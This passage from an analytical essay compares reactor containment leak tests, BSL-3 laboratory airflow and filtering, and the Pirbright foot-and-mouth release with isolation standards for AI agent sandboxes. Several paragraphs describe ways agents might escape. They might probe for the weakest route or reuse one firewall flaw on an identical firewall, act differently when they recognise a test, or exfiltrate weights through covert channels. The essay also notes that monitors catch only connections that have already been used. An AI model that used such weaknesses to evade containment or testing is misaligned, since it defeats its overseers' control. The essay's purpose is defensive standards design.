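Appendix J also bars operators from specially preparing the building for the test. They may not make repairs between the pre-test inspection and the test, and they must close the valves in the normal way, without tightening them afterwards. A supplementary test then checks the accuracy of the measurement, and the two results may differ by at most 0.25 *La*.

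Type B tests check for local leaks at penetrations, the places where cables, pipes and doors pass through the wall. US plants have 110 penetrations on average, and the operator pressurises them separately or in groups. Type C tests check for leaks through isolation valves, which close off pipes in an accident. The operator must normally apply the test pressure in the same direction as it would act in an accident.

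The combined leakage in the Type B and C tests must be below 0.60 *La*. For a plant with an *La* of 0.1% a day, that is 0.06% a day, or an average of about 0.0005% for each of 110 penetrations. Many small leaks can't add up to a large one because this limit applies to the total, whereas the Orange Book's values apply to single channels.

Operators could originally run later Type A tests at reduced pressure if they had first measured the building's leak rate at both full and reduced pressure. Suppose a new building with an *La* of 0.1% a day leaks 0.05% at full pressure and 0.03% at half pressure. The reduced-pressure limit is then 0.1 × (0.03 / 0.05) = 0.06%, and leakage in later tests must stay below three quarters of that, or 0.045%. This assumes the ratio between the two leak rates stays the same as the building ages. In 1995 the NRC introduced a second set of rules, under which every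 Type A test had to be run at full pressure. Testing a sandbox with a weaker agent and extrapolating to a stronger one relies on a similar assumption, but there is less evidence for the ratio.

### Fixed schedules and schedules based on performance

The original rules, now Option A, prescribe how often to test. Option B, the voluntary alternative from 1995, lets operators test less often if the building and its parts have performed well.

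| Test | Option A | Longest interval under Option B in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole building (Type A) | Three times in 10 years | 10 years |
| Most penetrations (Type B) | 2 years | 10 years |
| Air locks | 6 months, and within 3 days of opening when containment is required | Not eligible for the 10-year interval |
| Isolation valves (Type C) | 2 years | 5 years, or 30 months for some important valves |

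The NRC's *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (2023) allows up to 15 years between Type A tests and up to 75 months between Type C tests.

Cost was one reason for the change. A Type A test cost about $1.89 million, mostly because it usually kept the plant shut for three to five days, whereas a full set of Type B and C tests cost about $165,000. The cheaper local tests also found more leaks, detecting 99% of leakage events according to a 1988 review that the NRC cites. Testing also exposes workers to radiation, and the NRC estimated that longer intervals between tests would reduce their total dose across the industry by about 0.8 person-sieverts a year.

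All US plants operating in 2003 had adopted at least part of Option B. The NRC judged that the change was effective and had an insignificant effect on risk, but it had very little failure data from after the change. It also acknowledged that operators would probably take longer to discover a deteriorating building. Operators still have to inspect the structure visually between tests, which should limit how long serious damage goes unnoticed.

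The research behind Option B also raised doubts about how much *La* itself affects risk. According to a 1995 study, allowing 10 to 100 times as much leakage would increase risk only slightly. In an earlier study, the calculated cancer risk to individuals stayed below the NRC's safety goal even if the building leaked 100% of its air a day, a thousand times the typical limit for a pressurised-water reactor. Most of the risk comes from accidents in which the building breaks or radioactive material bypasses it.

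The NRC nevertheless postponed any change to the leak rates. The 1995 study estimated the savings from relaxing them at only about 10%, so operators had much more to gain from longer intervals between tests. In July 2026, the NRC proposed a reactor licensing overhaul that would amend several parts of its regulations, including Part 50, which contains the leak-test rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) suggests that it may be the most consequential in a generation.

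### Airflow, filters and waste in laboratories

The main US guide to laboratory safety comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. It describes four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, each with its own practices, equipment and building features. BSL-3 is for work with microbes that can cause serious disease if people inhale them.

Fans keep the pressure inside a BSL-3 laboratory lower than in the corridor, so air enters through gaps around the door and leaves through the exhaust system. A small gap in the wall is less serious than in a pressurised reactor building, because air flows in through it as long as the fans work.

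Inside the room, staff handle microbes in safety cabinets. Most of these cabinets have high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, according to the CDC. By the usual US definition, a HEPA filter stops at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which are among the hardest to catch, so at most 0.03% get through. If a second filter works equally well, it lets through at most 0.03% of those, or 9 in 100 million of the original particles.

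The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that hold particularly dangerous microbes and toxins, publishes minimum checks for BSL-3 rooms. It expects laboratories to carry these out before opening and at least once a year. Staff confirm that air flows inwards and that the airflow gauge agrees with what they observe. The program suggests releasing smoke near the door and watching where it goes (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023). Staff also check the equipment that sterilises waste, including liquid waste.

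| Requirement | How firmly the rules fix it |
|---|---|
| HEPA filter efficiency | Fixed number |
| Air flows into the laboratory | Fixed direction, confirmed by observation |
| Air does not flow out when equipment fails | Fixed requirement without a number |
| Verification of the laboratory | At least once a year |
| Calibration of airflow gauges | Annual calibration recommended for some types, not required |
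| Time and temperature for sterilising waste | Values validated for the equipment |

Airflow checks test the direction in which air moves and don't set a leak rate for the room. The architect Tiffini Lovelace told Tradeline (2014) that keeping air flowing inwards is easy in normal conditions, but that the flow can reverse while systems shut down and restart, because the parts take time to react. A test in normal conditions can miss this reversal, so testers have to cause failures deliberately. A sandbox needs the same kind of test, since a filter that blocks traffic in normal operation may behave differently while it restarts.

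Laboratories also set some of their own rules. Iowa State University's *Biosafety Manual* requires BSL-3 facilities to repeat their tests annually or after a significant modification, and allows changes to the verification criteria based on experience. The University of California has written its own design standards for BSL-3 laboratories with animals, based on the national guide and several other sources.

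### WHO's move away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization also used to publish a scale of four biosafety levels. In December 2020, its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* replaced the scale with a case-by-case approach, under which laboratories should balance their safety measures against the actual risk of the work.

Previously, laboratories tended to put each microbe in a risk group and assume that the group determined the biosafety level. WHO argues that the procedure and the amount of microbe matter too, and gives COVID-19 as an example. People can do a rapid test outside a laboratory, but growing the live virus requires much stronger protection. A level based only on the virus would be too strict for the rapid test or too weak for growing the virus.

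UAB's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021) describes the new edition as discarding both risk groups and the concept of biosafety levels. The edition does drop the numbered labels, but it keeps some of the grading. Every laboratory has core requirements and may have to add "heightened control measures". ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* matches these measures to topics formerly under BSL-2 and BSL-3, and "maximum containment measures" to BSL-4. The main change is that a laboratory selects heightened measures for a task instead of adopting a whole level.

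The latest US guide, also from 2020, keeps the four levels. WHO writes for countries with very different resources, and one of its reasons for allowing flexibility is that it makes better use of limited resources. The disadvantage is that two laboratories can assess the same work differently, and outsiders can't tell from a label what protection either one has. RAND had the same concern about letting AI developers define their own requirements.

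WHO's argument also applies to isolation levels for AI sandboxes. A standard that assigned a level to each model would require the same isolation whether the model was summarising a document or, with its safeguards removed, attacking a simulated network. Assigning a level to each combination of model, tools and task would fit better, but someone would have to assess every combination.

### The release at Pirbright

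On 3 August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads rapidly among cattle, pigs and sheep, broke out in Surrey, England. The virus was a laboratory strain. According to Raleigh (2007), in *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings*, all three organisations on a nearby site at Pirbright were working with it, namely the government's Institute for Animal Health and two private companies, Merial and Stabilitech. The *Sixth Report* of Parliament's Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills later concluded that the outbreak "almost certainly" originated at Pirbright.

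The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. Its chief executive said live virus could have entered the site's drains and had probably leaked from the pipes into the soil, in a statement reproduced in VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007). The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* reported that tree roots had pierced the pipes and some manhole covers did not seal properly. Heavy rain probably brought the virus to the surface.

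The virus reached the farms, and hundreds of animals had to be killed. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, quotes the HSE report as finding it likely that vehicles carried contaminated soil off the site between 20 and 25 July and passed along a nearby lane. The Scientist reports that the HSE also found that the site had not adequately controlled the movement of people and vehicles.

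In this account, the virus did not leave through the air, so filters and inward airflow could have passed every test without preventing the escape. The drains were also part of the boundary, because Merial gave its waste a first treatment and then piped it to the institute's plant for final treatment. The water could still contain live virus on the way, so the pipes had to be as secure as the laboratories.

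According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), the HSE found that Merial had complied with its duty to treat waste before sending it on. The HSE thought it likely that live virus had entered the drains from Merial's facilities, but could not be certain which laboratory was responsible. It recommended that Merial do more to inactivate the virus completely. A company could therefore meet its own requirement even though the site as a whole failed to contain the virus.

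A pressure or water test of the pipes at Pirbright, like the NRC's local tests, might well have revealed the damage. Better inspection might have done so too. Brian Spratt, who led a separate review, called the inspection and record-keeping "complacent".

### Slow leaks and sudden failures

A reactor building can leak slightly and still contain almost all of the radioactive material inside it. A flaw in a sandbox often lets nothing out until someone finds it, but an agent that can use it may then have the whole connection. An average leak rate of 0.1% a day would describe neither state well.

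But the NRC's research shows that reactors have the same problem. The leak rate describes an intact building, while most of the risk comes from accidents in which the building breaks or something bypasses it. A good leak-test result is much weaker evidence about those accidents than about an intact building. Digital systems can also leak gradually, for example through covert channels or the theft of model weights under an egress cap.

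The harm from a slow leak also depends on what leaks. If 1% of a building's radioactive gas escapes, people nearby receive roughly 1% of the dose they would receive if all of it did. But 1% of a model's weights is almost useless to a thief, even though the full set would give them the model, and almost any leak is enough to expose a password. A leak rate in percent a day is therefore a sensible measure for the gas, because the harm rises steadily with the amount released, but not for weights or passwords.

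### Contents that look for a way out

Air pressure in a reactor building acts on every crack at once, so a Type A test measures the total leakage through all the paths open at the time, including any the engineers have overlooked. The test can use clean air in place of radioactive gas because pressure drives both through whatever openings exist. Engineers can also calculate the highest pressure to expect.

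An agent may try many routes and concentrate on the weakest. It may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The digital equivalent of *Pa*, the peak accident pressure calculated for a reactor containment, would be the strongest attempt any agent might make, and nobody knows how to calculate that. Even AISI misjudged how long its own simulated network, Zero Energy, would withstand attack.

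A monitor on the only outgoing cable comes close to a Type A test, because it counts all the data that leaves by the cable, whatever route the data took to get there. But unlike pressurised air, which reveals a hole before an accident, the monitor can detect an open connection only when someone uses it. To find one earlier, a tester has to look for each connection separately and may not know where to look.

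The calculation for two HEPA filters in series is also less reliable for firewalls, because an agent can search for flaws. Passing the first filter doesn't help a particle pass the second, but an agent that gets through one firewall can use the same flaw to get through an identical one behind it. The second firewall then adds very little protection, which is why the SL5 draft requires encryption devices from different suppliers.

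Some threats in a laboratory are active, though. An animal can look for a gap in its cage, and a dishonest employee can carry a sample past every filter. Model weights are a passive file, but a thief or an agent may try to take them, so the operator has to estimate that opponent's abilities.

### Decay, growth and copying

Radioactive gas that leaks out is no longer in the building, and the rest becomes less dangerous over time. Iodine-131, one of the main hazards after a reactor accident, loses half its radioactivity about every eight days. That is a decay rate of about 0.087 a day, compared with a leak rate of 0.001. Even if the building leaked at that rate for ever, the share of the iodine that escaped before decaying would be

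0.001 / (0.001 + 0.087) ≈ 1.1%.

Containment reduces the release here mainly by holding the material while it decays. This helps much less with caesium-137, which takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. The same formula predicts that 94% of it would escape, although less would escape in a real accident because the pressure would fall and much of the caesium would settle inside the building.

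When a file is copied, the original stays on the server, so an inventory check finds nothing missing. The thief can then make any number of further copies. Delay still helps if the secret expires, as with the eight-hour keys in the 1993 guide to covert channels. A stolen model also loses some of its value when better ones appear, but the timing is too unpredictable to base a standard on.

Viruses resemble copied files more than radioactive gas because they can multiply after they escape. If each escaped particle had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an outbreak (an invented figure), the chance of an outbreak would be about 10% for 100 particles and 63% for 1,000. A smaller leak makes an outbreak less likely, but once the disease is spreading, its extent no longer depends on how many particles escaped. This is one reason to sterilise laboratory waste instead of merely limiting its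 flow. The same reasoning supports keeping passwords away from agents instead of relying on a cap.

### How quickly the boundary changes

Testing a whole building every 15 years makes sense only because concrete and steel usually deteriorate slowly. By contrast, someone can change a network setting in seconds and open a connection that did not exist during the last test.

Physical boundaries can also change quickly, as when a door opens or a fan stops and the airflow reverses. Appendix J therefore requires tests after certain events as well as on set dates. An operator who opens a penetration after its test must test it again before returning the reactor to an operating state that requires containment. A major modification also requires a new test of the affected area. The same rule would suit a sandbox, where any change to the network settings would trigger a new attempt to connect out from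 inside. Such an attempt takes seconds and costs almost nothing, whereas a Type A test closes a power plant for days. Operators can therefore test digital isolation every time the settings change, which is a clear advantage over physical containment.

Operators might reasonably test digital boundaries that change slowly, such as a data link that physically works in only one direction, less often after years of good results, as under Option B. This reasoning is much weaker for a barrier that has to resist an agent. Failure data showed no significant change in the performance of reactor valves after 1995, and the pressure they have to withstand did not increase every few months. Zero Energy withstood GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, so a long record of success against older models would have been a poor reason to postpone the next test.

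### Letting useful output through

A nuclear plant sells electricity, which contains no radioactive material. In a pressurised-water reactor, the reactor's water heats a separate water circuit through the walls of thin metal tubes, and steam from that second circuit drives the turbine. The reactor's water can therefore stay inside the containment while its energy leaves.

An AI model's useful output and stolen passwords are both data and leave by the same path, so a cap or filter has to handle both. Operators can't separate them as cleanly as a metal tube that passes heat but holds back water, although an egress cap partly separates model weights from useful output.

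Reactors don't always achieve complete separation either. In a boiling-water reactor, steam from the reactor leaves the containment to drive the turbine, so valves on the steam pipes have to close in an accident. In a pressurised-water reactor, the metal tubes can break, which the NRC lists as one way radioactive material could be released. Laboratories sometimes need to send out live samples. They can seal a sample in a strong container, but someone has to open the container before the recipient can use the sample.

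Once operators have shut down a reactor in an emergency, they no longer need steam for the turbine and can close the pipes that carry it, though they still have to remove heat. Cutting off an agent is easier in one respect, because a sandbox doesn't need cooling after it stops working. But a company may hesitate to do it if its customers depend on the agent.

### Doors, drains and repairs

Necessary openings are a weak point in both physical and digital containment. The studies behind Option B found very few failures in Type B tests, except at air locks, and the NRC did not extend its ten-year interval to them. An air lock has to open regularly and seal again each time. The allowlist for Claude Cowork had a similar weak point in the one service the product could not work without.

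The drains at Pirbright and the package store at OpenAI both served several users and carried material across the site, but neither was protected as a main boundary. Testing only the laboratory or the sandbox would have missed the route through them.

According to the World Socialist Web Site, the government minister responsible acknowledged that the occupants of Pirbright had also argued for a long time over who should pay to repair the drains. The open connection at Irregular also involved two organisations, but it arose from a misunderstanding. An isolation standard could reduce both problems by requiring a list of every shared service that names one organisation responsible for testing and repairing each. The list would miss any service that everyone had forgotten, so an outside inspector should also trace the pipes and cables independently.
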